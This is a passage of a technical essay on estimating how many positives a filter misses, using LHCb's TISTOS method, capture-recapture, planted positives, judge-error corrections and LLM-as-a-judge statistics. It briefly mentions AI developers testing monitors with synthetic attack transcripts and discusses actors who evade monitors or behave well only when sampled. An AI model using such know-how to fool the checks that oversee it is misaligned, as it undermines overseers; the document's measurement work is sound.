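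The efficiency is the number of triggered signal decays, N_trig, divided by the number of all signal decays, N_total. Nobody knows N_total, because the trigger has discarded the rest. But the fraction can be split in two:

efficiency = N_trig / N_total = (N_trig / N_TIS) × (N_TIS / N_total).

The first factor contains only saved events. The second is the chance that something other than the signal fires the trigger. If this chance is the same whether or not the signal also fires it, the TOS events are enough to measure it, and N_TISTOS/N_TOS can replace N_TIS/N_total. The result is

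efficiency = (N_trig / N_TIS) × (N_TISTOS / N_TOS).

Suppose there are 10,000 signal decays, the signal fires the trigger in 80% of them, and the rest of the event independently fires it in 10%. This produces 8,000 TOS events and 1,000 TIS events, of which 800 are both, so 8,200 events are triggered. The formula gives an efficiency of (8,200/1,000) × (800/8,000), or 82%, without using the total number of decays.

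In practice the two aren't quite independent. When one b quark has high momentum, the other tends to as well, so TIS events contain signals that are unusually easy to trigger on. The remedy is to divide the events into narrow ranges, or bins, of momentum and other relevant properties, and estimate the total in each. The example below has 5,000 decays in each of two bins:

| Signal momentum | TOS | TIS | TISTOS | Triggered | Estimated total (TIS × TOS / TISTOS) |
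|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,000 | 250 | 150 | 3,100 | 5,000 |
| High | 4,500 | 1,000 | 900 | 4,600 | 5,000 |
| Both together | 7,500 | 1,250 | 1,050 | 7,700 | 8,929 |

The true efficiency is 7,700/10,000, or 77%. Without bins, the formula gives 7,700/8,929, or 86%, and so a miss rate of 14% instead of 23%. With bins, the estimated totals add up to 10,000 and the efficiency is correct:

efficiency = N_trig / Σ (N_TIS × N_TOS / N_TISTOS), summed over the bins.

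Bins help only if they capture whatever makes the two causes correlated. Each bin must also be wide enough to contain enough TISTOS events for a reliable count. Albrecht and colleagues advise varying the bins and the choice of tag triggers, and treating the resulting changes as part of the uncertainty.

Even with good bins, the method can't measure the efficiency for events that fire the trigger only through a combination of signal and other particles. Their share is often small, and Albrecht and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.5% for b decays. A more serious limit is that the method fails for the last stage of the trigger. According to LHCb Starterkit's *Evaluating trigger efficiencies with TISTOS and TriggerCalib*, the signals physicists study come from that stage's own reconstruction, so every one of them is TOS and the formula always gives 100%. LHCb therefore uses TISTOS for earlier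 stages and needs another method for the last. *Measurement of the $B^0_s\to\mu^+\mu^-$ decay properties* (2021), for example, takes that stage's efficiency from simulation.

### How well the TriggerCalib package validates the method

LHCb's physicists used to write new code for these calculations in most analyses, which took days. TriggerCalib, a software package by Albrecht and colleagues, does them in minutes. Its developers tested it on simulated decays of a B meson into a kaon and two muons, with artificial background added. Three methods of removing the background gave efficiency estimates between 97.31% and 97.33%, with statistical uncertainties of about 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points.

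This is good evidence that the choice of background subtraction hardly matters for such a clean decay. It is weaker evidence for TISTOS itself, because all three estimates use the same formula and would share any error from dependence. A better test compares the estimate with the true efficiency, which a simulation records. Albrecht and colleagues rely on *Data driven trigger efficiency determination at LHCb* (Tolk, Albrecht and colleagues, 2014) for this comparison, and say that the estimates approach the true fraction as the bins get narrower. A conference talk, *Data-driven efficiencies of the LHCb High-Level Trigger in Run 3* (2024), also reports a successful validation on simulations of the upgraded detector, but gives no figures.

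The simulation would have to accurately model how strongly the signal correlates with the rest of the event. This is more plausible for b quarks, whose production physicists understand well, than for fraudsters or spammers.

### Capture-recapture with two classifiers

Biologists use the same arithmetic to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish, marks them and releases them, and that 10 of the 50 fish in a later catch carry marks. The first catch apparently took a fifth of the fish, so the pond holds about 500. In general, if two catches contain n₁ and n₂ animals and m animals are in both, the estimated total is

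N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

In TISTOS, N_TIS and N_TOS are the two catches and N_TISTOS is the overlap. Maxim, Harrington and Kennedy (1981), in *A Capture-Recapture Approach for Estimation of Detection Probabilities in Aerial Surveys*, use this approach when nobody has checked what is on the ground. They require that the detections be independent and that there be no false positives.

*Estimating missed actual positives using independent classifiers* (2005) applies the method to automated filters. One example is network intrusion detection, where a router may produce 300,000 to 500,000 connections a minute, too many for people to label. In the running example, the operator could build a second filter from different information and have people review everything it flags. Suppose they find 500 positives, 400 of which the first filter also flagged. The first filter's estimated recall is then 400/500,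 or 80%. Since it found 800 positives, the estimated total is 800 × 500/400, or 1,000. It therefore missed an estimated 200, of which the second filter found 100.

Reviewers don't have to read a random sample of unflagged items for this estimate. If the second filter also has a precision of 8%, they would read about 6,250 items, and the estimated miss rate would have a standard error of 1.8 points. The random sample in the previous section used 124,000 labels and gave an error of about 3 points.

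The two filters need to be independent only among positives, so that whether one catches a positive item doesn't affect the chance that the other does. They will still agree about most traffic, because most of it is harmless and both filters pass it. The 2005 paper relates this requirement to the information the filters use. If their inputs are independent among positives, their verdicts will be too. The paper proposes a quick procedure for choosing such inputs, because an exact search would take too much computing, and calls the first results on synthetic data promising.

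### When both detectors find the easy cases

Positives usually differ in how hard they are to detect, and what is easy for one filter tends to be easy for another. Suppose that half of the 1,000 positives are crude and half are well disguised:

| | Positives | First filter catches | Second filter catches | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 500 | 480 | 400 | 384 |
| Well disguised | 500 | 320 | 100 | 64 |
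| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 448 |

The estimated total is 800 × 500/448, or 893 positives, which implies 93 misses instead of the true 200 and a miss rate of 10% instead of 20%. The filters are independent within each row, so an operator who could sort the positives into crude and disguised would estimate 500 of each, for the correct total of 1,000. LHCb's bins serve the same purpose. But physicists know that momentum makes a decay easier to detect, and they can measure momentum, whereas a fraud team may not know what makes a fraud hard to catch.

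The size of the error depends on how the detection chances vary together. If a and b are an individual positive's chances of detection by the two filters, the estimate comes out close to

N × (average a × average b) / (average a × average b + covariance of a and b).

In the example, this is 1,000 × 0.40/(0.40 + 0.048), or 893. A positive covariance makes the estimated total too low. The blog Healthcare Economist gives the example of a bird count in which the same fat old birds keep getting caught. A negative covariance makes the estimate too high. An extreme case is using user complaints as the second detector for a spam filter, because nobody complains about a message that the filter kept out of the inbox. The two detectors therefore never catch the same message, and the formula gives an infinite number of spam messages.

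Positives that neither filter can detect are an even bigger problem. If a new type of fraud leaves no trace in the data that either filter uses, those cases appear in none of the three counts, and the estimate would be the same even if there were ten times as many.

A third detector can partly test for dependence because it can find positives that both filters missed. Among the positives it finds, the operator can check whether the second filter caught a larger share of those the first caught than of those the first missed. If so, the formula understates the misses. If not, the filters may still share a weakness among positives that the third detector can't find. Without assuming independence, the operator knows only that the first filter missed at least the 52 positives that the second one found and it didn't.

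### Planted positives

An operator can also create positives. A company can send its own staff fake phishing e-mails, and software in an airport X-ray machine can insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. AI developers similarly test monitors with synthetic attack transcripts. The operator knows that each planted item is a positive without asking a judge, and can plant as many as the system can handle. With 1,000 planted items and a recall of 80%, the standard error of the recall estimate is 1.3 percentage points.

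Planting known positives can test the people who analyze the data as well as the filter. In September 2010, a small group secretly added a simulated signal to the data of the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper about it before learning it was a test. One planted signal gives almost no information about the miss rate, but finding it showed that the analysis could detect a signal of that kind.

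A planted sample measures the filter's recall on the planted positives. If the operator in the last example plants 1,000 crude positives, the filter catches about 960, and the estimated miss rate is 4% with a standard error of 0.6 points. Planting 10,000 reduces the standard error to 0.2 points, but the estimate stays near 4% while the true miss rate is 20%.

The operator can do better by planting positives of each type and measuring recall for each. The filter would catch 96% of the crude ones and 64% of the disguised ones. Among the 800 real positives it flagged, reviewers would find 480 crude and 320 disguised. Dividing each number by the matching recall gives 480/0.96 + 320/0.64, or 1,000 positives, which is the true total. Averaging the two recalls according to the mix of flagged positives gives 83%, which is too high because disguised positives are underrepresented among those the filter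 flagged. Measuring recall by type still requires realistic plants of every type, and it can't account for a type that reviewers have never seen.

Where the operator plants the items matters too. An e-mail inserted just before the spam classifier skips the sender checks that real mail goes through first, so it can't show what those checks would do. When people do the screening, the planted items shouldn't be recognisable as plants. Planting them often may also keep security screeners more alert than they would be if they saw only real weapons, which are very rare.

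### Evidence that the plants resemble real positives

Physicists face this problem whenever they estimate a trigger's efficiency from simulated events. Albrecht and colleagues say that simulation alone isn't enough at LHCb, because it is hard to model such complicated selections accurately. Their solution for rare decays is to compare simulation with reality on a common decay that resembles the rare one. They measure the trigger's efficiency for the common decay with TISTOS, in real data and in simulation, and multiply the simulated result for the rare decay by the ratio:

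corrected efficiency = simulated efficiency × (real efficiency for the common decay / simulated efficiency for the common decay).

If the trigger accepts 84% of real common decays, 88% of simulated common decays and 90% of simulated rare decays, the corrected efficiency for the rare decay is 90% × 84/88, or about 86%. LHCb calculates the ratio of real to simulated efficiency in bins and applies it as a weight to each simulated event. It used this approach to compare how often B mesons decay into a kaon with two electrons and with two muons. The correction's accuracy depends on how closely the common decay resembles the rare one, so Albrecht and colleagues want the two to have similar energies and particle arrangements.

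A fraud team could do a similar test by building synthetic versions of real frauds that cardholders reported, then running both sets through the filter. If the filter catches 70% of the real frauds and 90% of the synthetic ones, the synthetic frauds are too easy to catch. The test needs reports that don't depend on whether the filter flagged the payment, which a team can get from a period when the filter wasn't blocking payments.

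An easier check is to compare the filter's scores for the real and planted positives it flagged. If the real ones mostly score just above the threshold and the planted ones far above it, many more real positives probably lie just below it. The operator could also ask experienced reviewers, or train a classifier, to tell the planted items from the real ones. Any difference they find may or may not affect the filter's scores. If they can't tell the items apart, that is some evidence that the planted items resemble real positives, but only the kinds already found.

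### Using a small reserve as a check

For the running example, the three approaches compare roughly as follows:

| Source of the estimate | Chance error in the miss rate | Most likely source of bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged items | 3 points | Mistakes by the judge | 124,000 labels |
| Second filter that finds 500 positives | 1–2 points | Both filters find the easy cases | Building the filter and about 6,250 labels |
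| 1,000 planted positives | About 1 point | Plants that are easier or harder than real positives | Making realistic plants |

Calibration samples have smaller chance errors than a random reserve, but those errors don't measure bias. A random reserve can reveal the bias, and even one too small to measure the miss rate well may be large enough to show that the calibration estimate is badly wrong.

The operator who planted only crude positives estimated a recall of 96%. If that were right, the 800 flagged positives would imply about 833 positives in all, and so only 33 misses. A judge labeling a random sample of 30,000 unflagged items would then find one miss on average, with only a 2% chance of finding four or more. With the true 200 misses, the judge would find about six on average, with an 85% chance of finding four or more. So a quarter of the 124,000 labels would probably be enough to reject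 the estimate from planted positives.

The same reserve is much less likely to expose the error in the capture-recapture estimate of 93 misses. If that estimate were correct, the sample would contain about three misses, and the judge would have to find at least seven before the operator could reject the estimate at a similar level of confidence. With 200 real misses, the judge would find that many only about 40% of the time.

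If the reserve agrees with the calibration sample, the operator shouldn't treat the smaller error as a guarantee. One miss in 30,000 items fits the planted recall of 96%, but by the limits in the previous section it also fits about 156 misses in total and a recall of 84%. If the reserve disagrees, its misses show what the plants lacked. The operator can then make new plants that resemble those misses, but needs a fresh reserve to check them.

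A second filter can also help without any assumption of independence. People review everything the second filter flags and count the misses, and the operator draws the random reserve only from items that neither filter flagged. In the example with crude and disguised positives, the second filter finds 52 of the 200 misses, leaving only 148 to estimate from the reserve. With 30,000 random labels, the typical error in the number of misses falls from about 80 to 69. That is a small gain for several thousand extra labels, but dependence between the filters can't bias the result, and a second filter that found more of the misses would reduce the error further.

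## Background and labelling errors among the apparent misses

The discussion so far has assumed that the judge makes no mistakes, but real judges sometimes label clean items as misses. Because nearly all unflagged items are clean, even a very accurate judge can report several times as many misses as there are.

Suppose the judge in the running example recognises every positive but mislabels 0.1% of clean items as positive. The unflagged pile contains 200 misses and 989,800 clean items, so a judge who read all of it would report about 1,190 misses, of which about 990 would be clean items. The miss rate would then appear to be 1,190/1,990, or about 60%, instead of 20%. A random sample would give the same wrong estimate on average, and a larger sample would reduce the random error but not this bias.

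| Clean items wrongly condemned | False alarms | Apparent misses | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 210 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 299 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 1,190 | 60% |
| 1% | 9,898 | 10,098 | 93% |

In the flagged pile, the same judge would wrongly mark only about 9 of the 9,200 clean items as positive, so 99% of its positives would be real, compared with 17% in the unflagged pile. An operator who tested the judge on flagged items would therefore not notice the problem.

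Experts make labelling errors too. Latapy, Magnien and Fournier (2012), in *Quantifying Paedophile Activity in a Large P2P System*, built a keyword filter to find searches for child abuse material on a file-sharing network. They asked 21 specialists, many from police forces and child protection organisations, to judge its output. The specialists cast 13,140 votes on 1,000 random unflagged searches, and 300 of those votes were for "paedophile" or "probably paedophile". Counted individually, the votes suggest that 2.3% of unflagged searches were positives, or about 2.4 million of the 107 million in the data. But when the researchers combined the votes on each search, only one of the 1,000 was judged positive. If the combined verdicts are right, nearly all of the 300 votes were false alarms.

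One positive was too few to estimate the miss rate, so Latapy and colleagues used searches made from the same internet address as a flagged search, within two hours of it. The specialists judged 754 of 1,000 such searches to be positives, and the filter had missed 185 of those (24.5%). The researchers treat this rate as a lower limit because someone who has used one word on the filter's list is likely to use another.

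### The Rogan and Gladen correction

If the operator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a short formula removes their average effect. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening. Let e be the true elusion rate, a the share of unflagged items that the judge condemns, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of positives it recognises) and f its false-positive rate (the share of clean items it condemns). The condemned items are either recognised positives or false alarms, so

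a = s × e + f × (1 − e).

Solving for e gives

e = (a − f) / (s − f).

In the running example a is 0.1202%, s is 1 and f is 0.1%, so e is 0.0202%, which is 200 misses.

The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and so a small error in f causes a large error in the answer:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated misses | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 299 | 27% |
| 0.10% | 200 | 20% |
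| 0.11% | 101 | 11% |
| 0.13% | −97 | Impossible |

The operator therefore has to measure f on a background sample of items known to be clean. If f is 0.1%, measuring it with a standard error of 0.01% requires the judge to examine 0.001 × 0.999/0.0001², or about 100,000 clean items. Even then, the uncertainty in f alone leaves an error of about 99 in the estimated 200 misses. Reducing that error to 40 would take about 610,000 clean items.

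Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines all the sources of error. If the judge examines n items from the reserve, m₀ known clean items and m₁ known positives, the variance of the estimated elusion rate is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − e)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + e² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

With 124,000 reserve items and 100,000 clean ones, the typical error is about 139 misses. The same reserve would give an error of 40 if the judge were perfect. Having the judge read the entire unflagged pile would lower the error only from 139 to about 104, because most of the remaining error comes from the background sample. The e² in the last term is tiny when misses are rare, so nearly all the calibration effort should go into clean items.

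### What can go wrong with a background sample

Small background samples can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies language models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, and uses another language model to judge the recommendations. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. An analyst can see that a negative rate is wrong, but equally large errors in the other direction would have looked plausible.

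In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. It wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs known to be different, and the researchers used this 3.2% false-positive rate to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. An exact 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%, and the researchers included this uncertainty in their own intervals. But none of the calibration pairs had two human-written comments, and the researchers call the assumption that the error rates apply to such pairs "plausible but untested".

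More labels wouldn't settle that second problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 288 audited items to correct the scores of 300 others, and notes that a larger audit would narrow the interval but the correction would still assume that error rates are the same in both sets. In the running example, a background sample of ordinary newsletters would understate f if the unflagged pile also contained many clumsy but honest sales letters.

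The background has to be free of misses, so somebody has to check at least the items that the judge condemns. Unchecked random unflagged items won't work, even though 99.98% of them are clean. The judge would condemn 0.12% of them, the same share as in the reserve, and the formula would then give zero misses.

### Reviewing the apparent misses again

Rechecking the items that the judge labels as misses is also a remedy in itself, and it takes much less work than the correction. A reserve of 124,000 unflagged items would contain about 25 misses, and the judge would add about 124 false alarms. If a more careful reviewer re-examines these 149 items and removes all the false alarms, the error falls back to 40 misses without any background sample.

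The second reviewer has to be able to recognise the false alarms, but items that misled one person often mislead another. If the second reviewer upholds a tenth of the false alarms, about 99 of the 990 in the whole pile remain, and the miss rate appears to be 27%. Reviewers are also more likely to agree with the first verdict if they know it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form on which people entered their labels displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards that verdict.

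A second review of the items the first judge marked as positive can't recover positives that judge overlooked. If the judge recognises only 60% of the misses, the review confirms 120 instead of 200, and the miss rate appears to be 13%. The other 80 are among about 989,000 cleared items, roughly one in 12,000, so finding them by random sampling would be even harder than the original task. It is easier to test the judge on known positives and divide the confirmed misses by its sensitivity, which here gives 120/0.6 = 200.

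### How physicists remove background

Physicists have the same problem when they measure a trigger's efficiency on real events, because some events that look like the signal are background, which often passes the trigger at a different rate. Suppose an independent trigger has saved 10,000 events that look like a particular decay of a B meson, of which 7,800 are real and 2,200 are chance combinations of unrelated particles. If the trigger under test accepts 90% of the real decays and 45% of the background, it accepts 8,010 events, and its efficiency appears to be about 80%.

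Nobody knows which events are real decays, but the particles from a real decay have a combined mass close to that of the B meson, about 5,279 MeV, while chance combinations are spread smoothly over a wide range. A plot of the number of events against mass therefore shows a peak on top of a gentle slope. Physicists call mass the discriminating variable, and they call the quantities by which they want to sort the real decays, such as momentum, control variables.

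**Sideband subtraction** estimates the background under the peak from the regions on either side of it. In their test of TriggerCalib, Albrecht and colleagues used a signal region from 5,255 to 5,310 MeV and left a gap of 10 MeV on each side before the sidebands began. The analyst counts the events in the sidebands, divides by the width of the sidebands to get a density, and multiplies by the width of the signal region:

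signal = events in the signal region − width of signal region × (sideband events / sideband width).

The analyst does this once for all events and once for those that the trigger accepted. With sidebands 100 MeV wide in total, the example might look like this:

| | All events | Accepted by the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Signal region (55 MeV) | 10,000 | 8,010 |
| Sidebands (100 MeV) | 4,000 | 1,800 |
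| Background per MeV | 40 | 18 |
| Background in the signal region | 2,200 | 990 |
| Signal | 7,800 | 7,020 |

The efficiency is 7,020/7,800, or 90%, which is correct. In the TISTOS method, the analyst subtracts the background from every count in the formula, separately in each bin. The method assumes that the background changes roughly linearly with mass. If another kind of decay produces its own peak under the signal, the sidebands don't show it.

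**Fit-and-count** can deal with such a peak. The analyst chooses one curve for the shape of the signal and one for each kind of background, then adjusts the curves and the number of events under each until their sum matches the observed distribution. The number of events under the signal curve is the signal count. The analyst repeats the fit in every momentum bin, for all events and for accepted ones, and divides the counts as before. The method's weakness is that it needs many fits. According to CERN's *Calculating trigger efficiencies*, the bins must be coarse enough for every fit to converge, and coarse bins can hide the correlations that binning is meant to remove.

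**sPlot** needs only one fit for each count. The analyst fits the curves to the events from all momentum bins together and uses the result to give each event a weight that depends on its mass. The weights average one over the signal and zero over the background, so their sum in any bin gives the number of signal events there.

A simplified version with only two mass regions shows where the weights come from. Suppose that 90% of the signal and 20% of the background lie near the peak. If u is the weight near the peak and v the weight elsewhere, then

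0.9u + 0.1v = 1 and 0.2u + 0.8v = 0,

which gives u = 1.143 and v = −0.286. A bin with 1,000 signal and 1,000 background events has 1,100 events near the peak and 900 elsewhere. The sum of their weights is 1,100 × 1.143 − 900 × 0.286, or 1,000, the correct number of signal events. The negative weights cancel the background near the peak.

This works only if mass and momentum are unrelated within the signal and within the background. If 95% of the signal in a high-momentum bin lay near the peak instead of 90%, the weights would give 1,071 signal events in that bin instead of 1,000. Albrecht and colleagues found that this assumption failed in their simulated decays. The peak was 7.6 MeV wide at low momentum and 7.1 MeV at high momentum, a difference far too large to be due to chance. All three methods still gave almost the same efficiency, as described in the previous section. The developers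 suggest that sPlot's errors may cancel when they affect every count equally.

The artificial background made this an easy test because its events fired the trigger on their own at half the signal's rate, regardless of their mass or momentum. Real background can be less regular, and Albrecht and colleagues recommend comparing the methods again for other decays.

All three methods measure the background in the same data as the signal, which is possible because some mass ranges contain only background. Operators of spam or fraud filters seldom have a variable that isolates background this way, so they need separate background samples.

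### When the judge and the filter make the same mistakes

If the judge overlooks the same share of positives in both piles, the estimated miss rate doesn't change. With a sensitivity of 80%, it would find 640 of the 800 flagged positives and 160 of the 200 misses, and 160/(640 + 160) is still 20%. But positives that are hard for the filter to detect are often hard for the judge too.

The previous section divided the positives into 500 crude ones, of which the filter misses 20, and 500 well-disguised ones, of which it misses 180. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of the crude ones and half of the disguised ones. It then finds 616 of the 800 flagged positives but only 109 of the 200 misses, so the miss rate appears to be 15% instead of 20%. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity on flagged positives, which is 77%, doesn't help, because dividing both counts by 0.77 leaves their ratio unchanged.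 The judge's sensitivity on the misses is 55%, and the operator can learn this only from positives that the filter missed.

The extreme case is using the filter's own scores to correct the labels it is tested on. Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, analyses an example from fraud detection. Undetected frauds are recorded as legitimate, while the opposite mistake is rare because wrongly accused customers complain. Statisticians call errors that depend on the true class class-conditional label noise. To clean the labels, an analyst might take the supposedly legitimate cases that the model scores highest, relabel them as fraud until the proportion of fraud matches the known rate, and then test the model on the result.

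In the running example, suppose that the records correctly label 700 of the 1,000 frauds, and that the filter flags 560 of them. The analyst then relabels the 300 highest-scoring cases among the rest as frauds. The filter flags all 300, whether or not they are frauds, so the relabelling adds no misses and recall appears to be 860/1,000, or 86%, instead of 80%.

Tittelfitz proves that it is the worst choice of its kind. Among all cleaning methods that make the same number of errors and arrive at the correct fraud rate, relabelling by the model's own score overstates its recall the most and understates its false-positive rate the most. For such methods, the error in recall is

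(wrong relabellings / all frauds) × (share of them that the filter flags − share of the overlooked frauds that it flags).

If 200 of the 300 relabelled cases are legitimate, then 200 frauds remain overlooked, and the filter flags 140 of them. The error is 200/1,000 × (1 − 0.7), or 6 points. (The paper's formula has a different factor in front because of a slip with conditional probabilities, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.) If the cleaning errors are unrelated to the filter's scores, the two shares in brackets are equal and the error disappears. Tittelfitz therefore argues that researchers should try to reduce the number of cleaning errors and also to decorrelate them from model scores.

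His remedy is to split the training data into slices, train a small model on each and let these micro-models vote on which labels to change. He compared this with relabelling by the model's own score and with CleanLab, a more cautious program that also uses the model's scores. The table shows the estimated false-positive rate when the true rate was 1%:

| Cleaning method | Amazon's cloud accounts | Public card-payment data |
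|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| CleanLab | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Micro-models | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| The model's own score | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Micro-models did best on both datasets, but they look reliable only on the public data, where Tittelfitz had added the label errors himself. On Amazon's own records, they estimated the rate at a fifth of its true value. That may be because the small models use the same recorded features as the large one and so share many of its mistakes. A person who investigates a random sample of accounts can use information that none of the models has.

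### Language models as judges

Since about 2023, many researchers have used language models to grade other models' answers, and a language model could read all 990,000 unflagged items for much less than people would charge. Statisticians have proposed two main ways to correct its verdicts with a smaller number of human labels. One is the Rogan and Gladen formula. The other is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which takes the share of items that the model condemns and subtracts its average error on the human-labelled ones:

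estimate = share condemned by the model − average of (model's verdict − human label).

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's contribution by whichever factor between zero and one makes the estimate most precise. If the model is useless, the factor is zero and the estimate is the average of the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no labels PPI is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's method in large samples, and that PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. They tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred one model, using human labels for a tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan and Gladen's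 method. Raw verdicts were sometimes so biased that intervals based on them never contained the true value.

However, the judges seem to have contributed little. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. Lee and colleagues similarly found, on the same website's data, that none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for the Rogan and Gladen estimate to beat human labels alone. Better judges may change this, since the strongest came closest and a smaller model was good enough on an easier benchmark.

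Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator, because PPI assumes that the labelled items resemble the rest. When they simulated a calibration set with a different share of positives, PPI was biased and Rogan-Gladen was not, provided that the judge's error rates stayed the same. The disagreement is about where the labels come from. An operator who draws them at random from the unflagged pile satisfies PPI's assumption by design, but one who reuses last year's labels has to rely on the judge's error rates being stable.

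A judge's error rates can differ between the systems it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on biology questions. The first was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put the first model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, because the judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, gave the right direction but overestimated the lead at about 15 points. An operator who compares two filters using one set of judge error rates takes the same risk, since each filter leaves different items unflagged.

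Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J, the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, as a warning sign. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. J is a sensible check when positives are common, but the judge in the running example scores 0.999 even though five-sixths of its apparent misses are false. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. For rare misses those limits would have to be very tight. If we know only that f lies between 0.09% and 0.11%, the number of misses could be anywhere from 101 to 299.

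The variance formulas from Chen and colleagues show how the methods would do in the running example. Suppose people label a random 124,000 unflagged items, and a language model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% reads the rest:

| Method | Typical error in the 200 misses |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 40 |
| Rogan and Gladen | 96 |
| PPI | 96 |
| PPI++ | 37 |

Two of the corrections give worse estimates than the human labels alone, and the best one is barely better. The language model's false alarms outnumber the misses by five to one, and estimating the number of false alarms adds more uncertainty than the model's labels remove.

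The operator would do better to use the model as the second filter described in the previous section, only to choose which items people review. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the misses. People review all of the roughly 1,170 items it flags, confirming 180 misses, and then review a random 20,000 of the items it clears. That sample will probably contain none of the other 20 misses, in which case, by the rule of three, up to 148 could remain. With about 21,000 human labels, the operator could then say that recall is at least 71%. Because people check a random sample of what the model clears, this limit holds whatever the model's error rates are, even if someone has written items to deceive it.

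## What an adversary changes in the estimate

Spammers, smugglers and fraudsters choose what they send, and many watch what happens to it. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) give the example of an internet provider that monitors its network for suspicious bursts of traffic in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*. Once the provider starts restricting the addresses it flags, attackers spread their traffic more thinly, and the monitor may miss the next attack. Feedback like this breaks the guarantees of many randomised algorithms. The estimate from a random reserve mostly remains valid, but it measures something narrower than operators often have in mind.

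### The estimate holds for whatever arrived

Suppose the operator puts each unflagged item into the reserve with probability p, and draws a new random number for each item after it arrives. In the notation of the Horvitz–Thompson proof, where yᵢ is 1 for each miss and cᵢ is 1 for each selected item, the error in the estimated number of misses is

error = Σ yᵢ (cᵢ/p − 1).

An attacker may choose item i after seeing the result of every earlier draw. But the draw for item i hasn't happened yet, so cᵢ still averages p and the term in brackets averages zero. The whole error therefore averages zero whatever the attacker does. By similar reasoning, its typical size is still √(M(1 − p)/p), where M is the average number of misses. With 200 misses and a reserve of one item in eight, the typical error is about 37 misses.

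The estimated number of attempts is still right on average when a fraudster retries until a 5% bypass lets a payment through, even though the draws determine when the fraudster stops. The fraudster needs 20 attempts on average, and the one released fraud in the bank's log has a weight of 20.

Repeated attempts with one card don't seem to make the estimated totals unsound, although Manapat thinks they invalidate the whole calculation. The error bars do need care. He suggests computing them by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the logged rows at random with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and measuring how much precision and recall vary. If the bank makes one draw per checkout session, the analyst should redraw sessions instead of rows.

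Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) prove a related result in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*. For any one class of items fixed beforehand, the class's share of a large enough random sample is probably close to its share of the stream, even if the adversary sees the current sample before choosing each item. Guaranteeing this for many classes at once takes a larger sample. In their example of an attack, the adversary submits a number, then picks the middle of the remaining range above it if the sampler kept it, or below it if not. The sampled numbers end up as the smallest in the stream, so the sample's median is far too low.

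A fraudster could in theory do this with payment amounts, but with whole-cent amounts of up to $1,000, the gap closes after about 17 payments. The attack needs unrealistic precision, and Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's bounds give the sample size needed to rule it out. Estimating the share of payments below one chosen amount to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes a sample of about 3,000, or about 12,000 to do so for every possible amount. A five-point margin is useless for rare misses, as it was in the elusion test, but the proof that the error averages zero applies to them too.

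Both arguments depend on new random numbers. Woodruff and Zhou discuss algorithms that pick their random numbers once and keep using them, so an attacker can gradually work them out from the results. An operator who chooses the reserved accounts by lottery in January and keeps them all year runs a similar risk.

### How quickly the miss rate goes out of date

The estimate describes the items that arrived while the operator was sampling. Suppose half of the 1,000 positives in the running example switch to a form the filter never flags, while the filter still misses a fifth of the rest.

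| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged positives | 800 | 400 |
| Misses | 200 | 600 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |
| Misses in a reserve of 10,000 unflagged items, on average | 2 | 6 |

Without a reserve, the operator would see only that the filter was catching half as many positives, and might conclude that attacks had declined.

A continuing reserve reveals the change fairly quickly. If the million items are one day's traffic, the operator could raise an alarm whenever the day's reserve contains six or more misses. That would produce a false alarm on about one day in 60 before the change and a correct alarm on about 56% of days after it. Detection takes longer if the correct labels arrive slowly, as with card fraud, and averaging over a long period adds further delay. A month after the change, the average miss rate over a 90-day window like Stripe's would still be only 33%.

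Shadow scoring has a related weakness because it measures a new filter before the filter has blocked anything, when nobody has had a reason to evade it. Recall is therefore likely to be higher in shadow mode than a few months after launch, at least where adversaries can easily change their methods.

### Actors who recognise the reserve

If people can tell when their items are in the reserve, they may behave well only then. Suppose half of the 200 misses come from such people. The reserve then reflects only the other 100 misses, and the miss rate appears to be 100/900, or 11%, instead of 20%.

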